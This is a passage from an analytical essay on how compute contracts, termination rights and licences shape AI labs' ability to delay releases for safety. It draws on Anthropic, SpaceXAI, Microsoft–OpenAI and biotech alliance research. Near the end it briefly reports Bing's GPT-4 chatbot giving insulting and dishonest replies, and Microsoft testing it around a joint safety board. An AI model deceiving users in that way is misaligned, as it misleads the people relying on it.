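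OpenAI's commitments to the cloud companies therefore seem to be at least as large as Anthropic's. Whether they are more restrictive depends on how much cash OpenAI has and how much of the spending is a firm minimum. OpenAI has disclosed neither, so the calculation below can be done only for Anthropic.

### What six weeks would cost

Anthropic's $70.7 billion for the year works out at about $1.36 billion a week, or $8.2 billion over six weeks. Anthropic owes that money whether or not it delays anything. The cost of a delay depends on how much of the capacity stands idle and on how much profit Anthropic loses because the next model arrives late:

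cost = weekly bill × weeks × idle share + lost margin.

If 10% of the capacity stands idle, the first part comes to $1.36 billion × 6 × 0.10, or about $0.8 billion.

To estimate the lost margin, suppose the new model would have brought in an extra $500 million a week, an invented figure equal to about 38% of Anthropic's average weekly revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A six-week delay would then lose $3 billion of sales. Computing costs were 58% of revenue that quarter, so the lost margin is the remaining 42% of those sales, or about $1.3 billion. Subtracting computing costs avoids counting the cost of the same chips twice. The formula also assumes that any capacity Anthropic puts to other work is worth what the company pays for it.

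Anthropic could easily cover the result. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Its public offering then raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic planned to sell about 97% of the shares itself, with existing holders selling the rest, so its part was about $79 billion before fees. The total is roughly $210 billion, not counting the $26 billion of shares that its suppliers bought.

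| Share of capacity left idle | Idle-capacity cost | Total with lost margin | Total as a share of $210bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1.3bn | 0.6% |
| 10% | $0.8bn | $2.1bn | 1.0% |
| 25% | $2.0bn | $3.3bn | 1.6% |
| 50% | $4.1bn | $5.3bn | 2.5% |
| 75% | $6.1bn | $7.4bn | 3.5% |

In the last row, which is close to the worst case, Anthropic would stop nearly all research and find no other use for the chips. Even then, it would lose less than 4% of its cash.

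Using the average weekly bill probably overestimates the cost of a delay this winter and underestimates the cost of one next summer, because payments rise as suppliers deliver more capacity. Anthropic's computing cost about $0.76 billion a week in the third quarter. Between late 2027 and 2030, the weekly bill averages about $2.25 billion, so leaving 10% of the capacity idle for the same six weeks would cost about $1.4 billion.

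Longer delays cost more, and the amount is harder to predict. At the rate in the 25% row, a full year's delay would cost about $29 billion, or 14% of the cash. The true figure would probably be higher, since customers who would wait six weeks for a better model might not wait a year.

A cost that is small compared with Anthropic's cash can still look large in its quarterly results. Rijo reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Losing $3 billion of sales in one quarter would have turned the second-quarter profit into a substantial loss, which a newly listed company would have had to explain. Anyone at Anthropic who feared the stock market's reaction would have more reason to worry about the quarterly results than about running out of money.

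Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing plays down how willing the company is to pay real costs for safety. The table suggests that it could afford substantial costs. It doesn't show whether Anthropic's managers think a delay is worth $2 billion, or would say so to new shareholders.

### What the idle chips could do instead

The idle share may be close to zero if Anthropic only postpones training. The same chips can usually run existing models for customers. Anthropic has recently been so short of capacity that it paid higher prices for short-term contracts. In the third quarter of 2026 it used $5.0 billion of computing under these contracts, about half of its total computing cost, and told investors that this capacity costs significantly more than comparable capacity under its long-term contracts.

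Anthropic also has a lot of research capacity that it could move. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research and development. The $9.7 billion looks too high for computing alone, because Zinner puts all of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at 55% of revenue, or about $9.0 billion. Even on Zinner's total, nearly three-quarters of the spending went to uses other than serving customers.

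Anthropic brought in about $6.80 of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers in that half-year. Suppose a six-week delay in training frees a quarter of its capacity, worth $2.0 billion. If Anthropic could sell a tenth of that capacity at the same rate, it would bring in about $1.4 billion of revenue, slightly more than the margin it would lose by launching the next model late.

This works only if customers are waiting for capacity. Once Anthropic has served everyone who wants its existing models at current prices, it has to cut prices or leave the remaining chips idle. The average of $6.80 is therefore too optimistic for a large amount of spare capacity. Customers may also lose interest in existing models if a competitor releases a better one during the delay.

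A six-week delay is probably too short for Anthropic to save money by giving up some of its expensive short-term capacity. Cape Fear Advisors points out that SpaceX earned about $5.0 billion in the third quarter from a single unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, and neither side can leave the SpaceXAI contracts with less than 90 days' notice. Notice given at the start of the delay would run out about a month and a half after the delay ended.

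Spare chips could also go to safety research, such as testing whether a model deceives its operators or can break into computer networks. This work brings in no revenue, so in financial terms it may look little different from leaving the chips idle. But if the tests are the reason for the delay, the capacity is not wasted, and Anthropic might have bought the same amount for safety research anyway.

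Holding back a finished model costs more because it doesn't free a large block of training capacity to offset the lost sales. Anthropic can run older models on the capacity it had reserved for the new one, but customers may pay less for them or use them less.

Fixed computing bills therefore give a lab more reason to object to some safety delays than to others. They may do little to discourage Anthropic from starting a training run six weeks late, but they put more pressure on a decision made just before a launch. This is unfortunate because the most alarming test results may appear only once the model is finished.

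Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). That would make it less dependent on cloud companies that own its shares, but it would still have to pay for the data centres during a delay, even if the chips were idle.

### Debt and safety in other industries

Omesh Kini, Jaideep Shenoy and Venkat Subramaniam found in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (2017) that companies with more debt, or closer to financial distress, were more likely to have to recall a product. A likely reason is that careful design and inspection cost money now, while the harm from skimping on them appears later. A company struggling to make fixed payments, such as interest, may therefore cut back on them.

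Recalls are an awkward measure of safety because they depend on both a product failing and the company deciding to deal with it. A company short of cash might delay a voluntary recall that a richer one would announce at once. If so, indebted companies would have even more faulty products than their recalls suggest. Badly run companies may also borrow more and make worse products, without the debt causing the faults.

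Airlines provide evidence from an industry where safety failures are easier to see. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Nancy Rose studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. Less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents and other safety incidents, and the link was strongest among the smaller carriers.

Gordon Phillips and Giorgo Sertsios later compared airlines in financial distress with airlines in bankruptcy, in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* Service quality fell when airlines were in distress, but was better in bankruptcy than in distress. An American airline in bankruptcy can keep flying while a court holds off its creditors, so this is some evidence that pressure to make payments lowers quality, and that bad management isn't the only cause. However, they measured quality by things like lost luggage and late flights,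 which are very different from crashes.

Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw found in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016) that worker injury rates were higher at companies with more debt. A company's injury rate also rose after its cash flow fell and declined after cash flow improved. A permanent difference between careful and careless managers can't easily explain these changes, so they support a causal link better than a simple comparison of companies would.

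A commitment to pay for computing capacity works much like a loan during a delay, because the payment falls due whether or not the lab earns anything. The main obstacle to applying these studies to Anthropic is that it has plenty of cash, whereas in most of the studies managers plausibly cut safety spending because they were short of money. Anthropic could pay the current year's $70.7 billion almost three times over without selling anything, and Mowshowitz reports that it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. On that basis, its commitments should have little effect on safety today.

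The evidence is more relevant to a lab with similar commitments and much less money. It also points to a less visible kind of damage. The indebted companies in these studies perhaps tended to spend a little less on maintenance or inspection. They did not usually make a public choice between safety and profit. A lab under the same pressure might keep its launch date and cut two weeks from its testing, which outsiders would find much harder to notice than a cancelled delay.

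Safety inspectors limit how far an airline can cut spending. American AI labs have no such inspectors to satisfy before a release, so financial distress could do more harm there than it did at the airlines.

Anthropic might look more like the companies in these studies by the end of the decade. Its commitments average $117 billion a year from late 2027, while its third-quarter revenue, annualized, is about $68 billion. The bills will remain manageable if revenue keeps growing quickly. A delay today would cost 1% of Anthropic's cash, but if growth stalls, the same delay could come when the company has little cash left and a payment due to Google the following month.

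## Ending the deal: termination rights

A lab in a long safety delay could reduce its bills by giving back computing capacity, if its contracts allowed it. Its suppliers might also want to end those contracts. A cloud company that could switch off a lab's chips at any time would have strong leverage against a delay, even without a vote or a board seat.

Some drug companies have this kind of power over their research partners. Economists have studied which contracts give them that power and what makes a threat to leave believable.

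### Leaving at will and leaving for cause

A drug company with the right to leave an alliance at will doesn't need a reason. It gives the notice that the contract requires and stops paying. If it can leave only for cause, it has to wait for an event listed in the contract, such as the partner's bankruptcy, an uncorrected breach by the partner or, in some alliances, a danger to patients. The partner can dispute in court whether the event happened.

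The value of either right depends on who owns the drug afterwards.

| | Rights return to the research firm | Rights go to the drug company |
|---|---|---|
| Drug company can leave at will | It gives up the drug by leaving, so it leaves only if the drug looks poor or it has a better use for the money | It can stop paying and keep the drug |
| Drug company can leave only for cause | The firm is fairly safe as long as it keeps its promises | The firm could lose its drug through a breach, so the partners may fight over what counts as one |

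A drug company that can end a contract at will and take the drug with it has a great deal of power over its research partner, yet some research firms sign such contracts.

### Paying for one project and getting another

Lerner and Malmendier offer an explanation in *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements* (2008; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2010). Executives told them that drug companies worry that research partners will spend the drug companies' money on other projects. A research firm usually has several projects under way, and it keeps all the profit from any drug it owns outright. Its scientists may also prefer work that will impress other scientists.

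In 1993, Alkermes sued its partner Cortex Pharmaceuticals over Cortex's research on a drug for cerebral vasospasm, a narrowing of the arteries in the brain. Alkermes alleged that the research violated its exclusive right to develop treatments for neurological disorders.

The partners can list the experiments in the contract only if they have already chosen a compound. Otherwise, the drug company may be able to see that the scientists have drifted onto other work, but it would struggle to prove this to a judge.

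In Lerner and Malmendier's model, the best available contract lets the drug company leave at will. If it leaves, it takes the rights to the drug and to anything else that came out of the research. If it stays, it gets only the drug, and the research firm keeps the rest. Scientists who neglect the drug for side projects therefore risk losing those projects. The contract also sets payments that depend on whether the drug company stays or leaves, to discourage it from leaving a partner that has done good work.

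### When a threat to leave is credible

In this invented example, a drug company has already paid for the first stage of research. The drug is worth $100 million to the company if the research firm's scientists concentrated on it, and $40 million if they spent much of their time on side projects. The company loses half of that value if it leaves and finishes the drug without them. The side projects are worth $20 million to the research firm if it did little work on them and $50 million if it did a lot. The drug company could get only 30% of that value from them.

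| What the drug company gets | Scientists concentrated on the drug | Scientists worked on side projects |
|---|---|---|
| If it stays | $100m | $40m |
| If it leaves with no rights | $0 | $0 |
| If it leaves with the drug | $50m | $20m |
| If it leaves with the drug and the side projects | $56m | $35m |

In every case, the drug company does better by staying, so its threat to leave is not credible. The scientists can work on their side projects and expect the company to tolerate it.

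Now suppose the contract requires the drug company to pay the research firm $10 million if it stays. If the scientists neglected the drug, the company gets $30 million by staying and $35 million by leaving with all the rights, so it leaves. If they concentrated on the drug, the company gets $90 million by staying and $56 million by leaving, so it stays. The research firm ends up with $30 million if it does the work it promised and nothing if it doesn't.

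The transfer of rights makes this threat much cheaper to create. The payment for staying would have to be at least $40 million if the drug company left with nothing, $20 million if it left with the rights to the drug, and $5 million if it left with the side projects as well.

In general, the contract works if

The payment for staying minus the payment for leaving is at least (1 − *a*) × *D*₁ − *e* × *S*₁ and less than (1 − *a*) × *D*₂ − *e* × *S*₂.

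Here *a* is the share of the drug's value that the drug company keeps if it leaves, and *e* is the share of the side projects' value that it can use. *D*₁ and *S*₁ are the values of the drug and the side projects if the scientists neglected the drug, and *D*₂ and *S*₂ are the values if they concentrated on it. In the example, the payment for staying must exceed the payment for leaving by at least $5 million but less than $44 million.

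The drug company may also be too eager to leave. Suppose it could finish the drug alone and keep 95% of its value. Even after excellent work, it would get $101 million by leaving with all the rights and $100 million by staying, so the contract needs a fee for leaving. A $5 million fee is enough to keep the company in the deal after good work, but not after bad work.

The research firm's finances matter because a firm without cash can't pay anything when the deal ends. A firm with cash could promise the drug company $6 million if the deal ended, which would make the drug company's threat credible without any payment for staying. A large enough promise could even replace the transfer of the side projects. Lerner and Malmendier therefore expected vague research plans to be linked to harsh termination clauses among poor firms, but not necessarily among rich ones.

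### Evidence from 580 contracts

To test the model, Lerner and Malmendier examined 580 research agreements that biotechnology firms signed between 1980 and 2001. They left out deals with universities, renegotiations of earlier deals, and cases where the funder owned at least half of the research firm or had an option to buy it. They treated the lack of an identifiable lead product, meaning a particular drug candidate, as a sign that the partners couldn't specify the research in advance. No lead product was identifiable in 37% of the contracts, and another 11% were ambiguous.

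The research firms had plenty of opportunity to divert effort. The typical firm had signed four other research agreements in the previous three years, three of them in overlapping technologies. In a random sample of 100 contracts, the research firms' patents also cited about twice as many scientific articles and other non-patent sources as the funders' patents, which suggests that the research firms' scientists had more academic interests.

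Nearly all the contracts contained some right to terminate, and 39% gave the funder what Lerner and Malmendier call an unconditional right. Only 11%, or about 64 contracts, combined this with broad rights to the research. The combination appeared in 15% of the contracts without a lead product and 9% of those with one. The odds of stronger termination terms were nearly twice as high without a lead product, after adjusting for the firm's patents, finances and other differences.

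The role of the firm's finances is less certain. The link was clear among firms with below-median income. Among richer firms it was about half as strong and statistically insignificant, which is consistent with the model. But the difference between the two groups was also insignificant, so the data don't establish that a firm's finances change how partners use these clauses.

A funder might instead want an easy exit because it doubts the research firm's ability. In that case it would have little use for the firm's other inventions, and a free right to terminate should be more common in vague projects even without the transfer of rights. Lerner and Malmendier found no such pattern. The link between vague projects and termination rights that come with a transfer of rights was also stronger among firms that reputable investment banks had taken public, which were presumably the better firms.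 Lerner and Malmendier could not rule out that firms without a lead product had less bargaining power.

The model still explains only a minority of contracts, since 85% of those without a lead product did not use the arrangement it predicts. Lerner and Malmendier think their sample understates how common the arrangement is, because public filings over-represent larger firms. They studied the contracts' terms, so their results don't show whether the threat of termination kept scientists on the agreed project.

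An investor could see an AI lab's safety research as much like a side project. Suppose the investor pays for a more capable model, and the lab spends four months checking whether that model deceives its users. The investor may see little return from those months and be unable to specify in a contract how much checking is too much. A right to leave at will and take the model would give it a powerful way to discourage the work. Anthropic's disclosures about its deals with Google and Amazon show no sign of such a right, although a licence that outlasts a partnership could have a similar effect.

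### Shares and the option to stop

Many drug companies that fund research also own part of the firm doing it. Robinson and Stuart (2002), in *Financial Contracting in Biotech Strategic Alliances*, examined 126 alliances from the 1990s in which small firms did early genetic research for larger companies. In 81 of them, the larger company took shares in the research firm, and these stakes averaged roughly 5% of the firm's value.

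Funders were more likely to hold shares when the research was harder to define in advance. One likely reason is that a funder with shares loses less if the scientists neglect the agreed drug and discover something else, because it gets part of the benefit.

Every contract in the sample released money in stages tied to research milestones, so a drug company might be able to stop funding a disappointing project even without the right to end the whole agreement at will. Bristol-Myers Squibb, for instance, agreed to fund research at Cadus, a small firm, for three years, with an option to extend.

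Owning shares also makes leaving more expensive for a funder. If its departure cut the research firm's value by $100 million, a 5% stake would lose $5 million. In the worked example, this would double the payment needed to make the threat credible, from $5 million to $10 million.

The same effect is much larger at Anthropic. Google's stake is worth more than $100 billion, so a dispute that reduced Anthropic's value by 10% would cost Google over $10 billion. This makes it less believable that Google would cut off Anthropic's computing capacity to punish a delay.

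Robinson and Stuart nevertheless thought that shares gave funders some control even without votes or board seats. Their evidence was that many contracts prohibited the funder from buying more shares on the open market. That evidence is fairly indirect, because a small firm might want such a rule simply to prevent a takeover.

They also found that some contracts required a certain number of working hours on particular tasks, and many required the drug company to develop the partner's drug as vigorously as its own. Industry insiders knew of no formal way to monitor these promises. The partners presumably relied on each other's wish to keep a good reputation, which may matter as much as any termination clause when two companies expect to deal with each other for decades.

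### How Anthropic can leave its cloud contracts

Zinner reports that Anthropic can end its capacity agreements with Microsoft, Google and Amazon only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to correct the breach. It can also cancel the parts of the Microsoft agreement that cover capacity Microsoft never delivered. These terms were still in the amended registration statement of 10 November, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026).

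Anthropic could not use a safety delay to avoid the minimum payments it owes, however good its reasons, because its own delay is not a breach by Google.

Lerner and Malmendier would regard these contracts as easier to leave than their wording suggests. They counted a right to terminate for breach as unconditional, because a company can allege a breach, stop performing and wait for the other side to sue. The other side must then show that the termination was unjustified.

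That argument is weaker for contracts of this size. If Anthropic terminated its contract with Google and a court later found no serious breach, Anthropic could be liable for much of the remainder of its commitment of at least $121.3 billion. A small biotechnology firm might decide that suing a drug company isn't worth the expense, but Google would sue.

OpenAI's position is much harder to judge because most of the value of its signed computing contracts, which AIStockWire puts at $730.4 billion, has no disclosed cancellation terms. AIStockWire marks $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable and none of any other buyer's. This may reflect differences in disclosure more than differences in the contracts, since Anthropic had to describe its terms before it could sell shares to the public.

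### SpaceXAI's 90 days

Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, are easier to end. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel each agreement on 90 days' notice. The earliest possible exits are therefore in early April and at the end of May, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

This flexibility would help Anthropic only in a long delay. At the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, both agreements together would cost Anthropic $37.2 billion over a year. If it gave notice at the start of a year-long pause, it would pay about $9.2 billion during the notice period and save $28 billion.

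SpaceX can use the same clause, and there is reason to think it might. Musk wrote in May 2026 that the deal's short term was "our request, not Anthropic's". In June, SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that if the agreements ended, it could easily move the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models.

SpaceX had a reason to make the contracts sound easy to end, because it was arguing that it didn't have to publish them since its business did not depend substantially on Anthropic. By the third quarter, the customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue. In June, the agreements allowed either side to give notice after three months. By October, Anthropic had agreed to pay about two and a half times as much each month at full delivery, and neither side could give notice until 2027.

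Whether SpaceX's threat is credible depends on how quickly it could find another customer. If it could rent the chips to someone else the next day for 5% less, leaving would cost it about $155 million a month. If the chips stood idle for three months first, it would lose $9.3 billion. Computing capacity was scarce in 2026, so the first case may be more realistic, but few customers could rent that much capacity at once.

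However, a safety delay would give SpaceX little reason to end the deal. Anthropic would still owe the same monthly fee, and SpaceX might welcome the delay because it builds competing models. SpaceX seems more likely to use its termination right to demand a higher price or to reclaim the chips for its own models.

The clause could still discourage caution even if SpaceX never threatened to use it, because Anthropic can't be sure how long it will have the chips. Suppose Anthropic needs them for a three-month training run that starts in early January. The run would finish at about the earliest date SpaceX could end the first agreement. If Anthropic postponed the run by six weeks to do more safety tests, it might lose the chips halfway through.

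Replacement capacity may arrive too late to remove that risk. Cape Fear Advisors found that nearly all of Anthropic's conditional or terminable commitments fall due after September 2027, months after SpaceX could leave. One of the suppliers, Nscale, has promised only its "best efforts" to find financing.

### Can a cloud company leave or suspend service?

Anthropic has disclosed how it can end its deals with Microsoft, Google and Amazon, but outsiders know much less about how those companies can end them, because the exhibits Rijo lists do not include the contracts. Cloud companies usually reserve the right to suspend customers that don't pay or that endanger their networks, so these contracts probably include a similar right.

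Postponing a model should not by itself breach Anthropic's promise to buy computing capacity. Anthropic's known obligation is to pay, which it can do even if the capacity goes unused. A delay would cause a breach only if it left Anthropic unable to pay or prevented it from doing something else the contract required. For instance, an agreement to sell Claude through a partner's marketplace might set a deadline for supplying new models, but no such deadline is publicly known.

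A reckless release might be more likely than a delay to cause a breach of contract. If a new Claude model broke into another company's systems from Amazon's data centres, Amazon could have good grounds to suspend service. Holding the model back would reduce that risk.

The bigger worry may be a supplier that claims a breach without good grounds. Because it controls the chips, it could cut Anthropic off before a court ruled on the claim. Anthropic might eventually win damages, but it would have lost customers in the meantime.

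Ending the deal would also hurt the supplier. Google would risk losing payments that average about $16.5 billion a year, as well as the value of its shares, and other cloud customers would wonder whether they could rely on it. Google therefore probably wouldn't carry out a threat to terminate in a dispute over a few weeks' delay. The threat would be more believable if Anthropic had already missed payments and another customer was waiting for the chips.

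Amazon has a milder option through its interest-free loans to Anthropic. Zinner reports that when $6.2 billion of older loans come due, Amazon can choose to recover the money by withholding payments it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. This makes the debt easier to collect if relations turn bad, but it does not entitle Amazon to demand early repayment because of a delay.

### Protection from withdrawal, and the difficulty of shrinking

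If Google, like Anthropic, can end their contract only after a serious uncorrected breach, the contract protects Anthropic when it decides on a delay. Google would have to keep supplying chips until 2033 even if it disliked the decision. Guedj suspected that rigid contracts had a similar effect in drug alliances, keeping large companies committed to projects they might otherwise have dropped.

In exchange for this protection, Anthropic gives up its own freedom to leave. A lab that decided to train smaller models for safety reasons, or to stop training for two years, would still owe the minimum for capacity it had ordered when it expected to keep growing. Under the SpaceXAI agreements, by contrast, Anthropic can cut back after 90 days' notice, but it could also lose capacity it wants to keep.

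The long contracts therefore suit a short pause better than a long one. If Anthropic paused for six weeks, it would mainly want to know that the chips will be there when it resumes, which these contracts should ensure. It would want to stop paying during a two-year pause, so the other kind of contract would suit it better.

Anthropic could ask a supplier to change the contract. These agreements have changed often, though most of the known changes have made them larger. Rijo reports that the minimum commitment to Google in Anthropic's filings rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion within a week. While chips are scarce, Google might gladly take some back and rent them to another customer at a higher price. If several labs paused at once, or demand for AI fell, Google would have nobody else to rent them to and much more reason to hold Anthropic to the minimum.

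## Licences: what a partner can do with a model the lab holds back

Even if a lab freely decides to hold back a model, a partner that already has the right to use the model may be able to put it into its own products. The partner would then have no need to forbid the lab from delaying the release or to make the delay expensive.

What a partner can do with a model the lab holds back depends on the partner's rights. A distributor can sell access only to models the lab supplies, so it cannot sell one the lab withholds. A partner licensed to use the lab's model may be able to run it, modify it and build it into its own software, provided it also has the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine the model's output. Some partners also have rights to the lab's research methods. If the lab postponed training a model, such a partner could in principle use those methods to train a similar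 one.

### Microsoft's licence from 2019 to 2026

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would raise money by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. OpenAI's charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the companies' later statements about the terms.

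The table shows how the main terms changed. The October 2025 terms are from OpenAI (2025), and the April 2026 terms are from OpenAI (2026). An API is the connection through which other companies' software uses a model.

| Agreement | What Microsoft could use | Exclusivity | Effect of reaching AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Some technologies developed before AGI | Preferred commercial partner; exclusive cloud provider | Commercial rights would end |
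| 2023 | Full terms unpublished | Exclusive cloud provider | Commercial rights would end |
| October 2025 | Models and products through 2032; research methods until AGI or through 2030 | Exclusive licence, and exclusive hosting of OpenAI's API, until AGI | Exclusivity, research rights and revenue sharing would end |
| April 2026 | Models and products through 2032 | None, but products launch first on Microsoft's cloud | No stated effect |

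The licence gave Microsoft a way to carry on without OpenAI. In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, "We have all of the rights to continue the innovation," in an interview quoted in the FTC staff's report. He may have exaggerated to reassure customers. But a funder that can finish a project alone has less to lose from a quarrel, as in Lerner and Malmendier's model of drug alliances.

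The spring 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced more testimony about Microsoft's position. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, recalled Nadella saying during the same crisis that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". She took this to mean complete control, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field, who covered the trial for The Verge. Zilis was a witness for Musk, though, and the CMA had earlier found that Microsoft influenced OpenAI's commercial policy but didn't control it.

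Since April 2026, OpenAI has been free to license its models to others and to sell all its products through any cloud. Foley reports that Microsoft had earlier hinted that it might dispute OpenAI's distribution deal with Amazon but took no legal action. OpenAI can now turn to other distributors if Microsoft objects to a delay. But each new licensee is another company that might want to use a model OpenAI is worried about.

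OpenAI's products must still launch first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need. Foley takes this to mean unable or unwilling, although the literal wording requires both. The clause determines where products launch first but doesn't oblige OpenAI to launch anything. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books* that by early September 2026 Microsoft was selling access to GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most capable model.

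A first-launch clause could interfere more with a cautious release than with a decision not to release. Suppose OpenAI wanted to test a risky model with 20 customers on its own service, where its staff could watch for misuse. If the test counted as a product launch, OpenAI might have to offer the model on Azure first or ask Microsoft for an exception.

The April agreement also changed how much Microsoft loses from a delay. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, but only up to a total cap, which neither company has published. If the cap were $40 billion, for example, and OpenAI were on course to reach it in 2029, a delay that reduced the 2027 payments by $1 billion would make OpenAI reach the cap slightly later, and Microsoft would still get $40 billion. If OpenAI were on course to pay only $35 billion by the end of 2030, the same delay would reduce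 Microsoft's total to $34 billion.

Microsoft no longer has to share revenue with OpenAI. It presumably keeps more of what it earns from selling OpenAI's models, which gives it a stronger interest in having new ones to sell.

### The AGI clause

For several years, OpenAI appeared to have one way to keep its most powerful models from Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. Altman told senators in May 2023 that "AGI technologies are explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern" (*Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate*).

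According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly feared that it would do so too early. But the 2023 agreement seems to have limited when OpenAI could make that decision. Willison cites reporting by The Information that OpenAI would count as having reached AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. FTC staff noted reports that Microsoft's own share of the profits was capped at $92 billion. Microsoft's rights would therefore have lasted until OpenAI's technology could earn Microsoft nearly all the profit it was entitled to.

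Profit is a poor measure of danger, because a model might earn $100 billion by processing insurance claims, and one that could break into power stations might earn very little. If the reported definition is right, the clause would not have helped OpenAI withhold a dangerous model that was still far from earning $100 billion.

The clause also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to declare AGI, because a declaration would have freed it from obligations to its largest partner. Microsoft could have suspected this motive whenever OpenAI described a model as too powerful to share.

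In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration that OpenAI had reached AGI. They also extended Microsoft's licence to models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". OpenAI could therefore no longer reserve those models for its non-profit, although reaching AGI would still have ended Microsoft's exclusivity and its share of OpenAI's revenue. The companies haven't published who decides which guardrails are appropriate. If Microsoft has to agree to them, it could dispute those OpenAI proposes.

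Willison and Foley both conclude that the April 2026 amendment ended the clause, because OpenAI's payments no longer depend on its technical progress. OpenAI can now describe a model as dangerously capable without seeming to want a way out of the contract, but it can't cut off Microsoft's access by doing so.

### Does the licence cover unreleased models?

OpenAI and Microsoft have published only summaries of their agreements. According to the October 2025 summary, Microsoft's rights to "research" covered models "intended for internal deployment or research only", as well as the confidential methods used to develop OpenAI's models and systems. OpenAI therefore could not deny Microsoft rights to a model just by keeping it internal, at least until the research rights expired.

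A finished model that OpenAI meant to sell but then held back is harder to classify. If OpenAI's original intention counts, Microsoft has rights to the model through 2032, as it does for any other model. If the decision to hold it back makes it an internal model, those rights end in 2030 at the latest. Under the October terms, Microsoft seems to have had rights to the model in either case.

Microsoft might have rights to a model without having a copy or being free to sell it. Microsoft and OpenAI haven't published when OpenAI must hand over the weights, or whether Microsoft may launch a model that OpenAI hasn't launched. A sensible contract would probably let OpenAI finish its safety tests first, but outsiders don't know whether the actual contract does.

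The April 2026 summary mentions only models and products. The companies may have left the research rights unchanged, or Microsoft may have given them up.

Those rights matter most if OpenAI postpones training. The October agreement allowed Microsoft to use OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI, alone or with other companies, subject to limits on computing power that would apply until OpenAI declared AGI. OpenAI said these limits were significantly above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time. If OpenAI had postponed a model, Microsoft might therefore have been able to train a similar one, provided it had enough chips and skilled researchers.

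Microsoft has had access to unreleased models in practice. It has said that OpenAI shared its next-generation model with it in the summer of 2022. In February 2023, Microsoft launched a chatbot in Bing based on that model, GPT-4. OpenAI did not release GPT-4 itself until March.

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to move slowly because the chatbot might give inaccurate or strange answers. Microsoft went ahead, and within days users found that the chatbot's replies could be insulting, dishonest or sulky. Microsoft then restricted how they could use it.

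This is probably the best public example of a partner releasing a frontier model sooner than the lab thought wise. We can't tell from it whether OpenAI could have stopped the launch, because there is no public sign that it tried. OpenAI had also chosen to share the model, and may have accepted the risk because it wanted the partnership to succeed.

### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

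OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models before release. Former OpenAI insiders have said that Microsoft used GPT-4 in India without waiting for the board's review.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an account from a book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter. In winter 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.

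Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, described the same incident when she testified in Musk's lawsuit. She said Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 through Bing in India before the safety board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Campbell did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she thought OpenAI needed to establish reliable habits before its models became more powerful.

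Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said some of the staff thought Microsoft had put an updated GPT-4 into Bing without testing it properly. It also reports that Microsoft denied the claim when it first became public.

Microsoft had earlier acknowledged other tests in India. It said in February 2023 that it had begun testing a chat feature there in late 2020, using "earlier models", according to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney*. This is consistent with the insiders' accounts if Microsoft later gave some users GPT-4, but it doesn't confirm that Microsoft did so.

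Campbell's testimony and Hagey's account make the claim fairly credible, though both may rely on the same people at OpenAI. The trial didn't settle the matter. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that Musk lost in May, but his case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its non-profit purpose. Microsoft's lawyers mostly tried to distance the company from the events. Robertson and colleagues noted that the lawyers kept asking witnesses to confirm that Microsoft had not been present.

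If the insiders are right, Microsoft could get round the safety review without pressuring OpenAI, because it had the model and a search engine with millions of users and could start the test by itself. A joint committee can prevent this only if the partner waits for its decision, and OpenAI's directors couldn't enforce the rule if nobody told them Microsoft had broken it.

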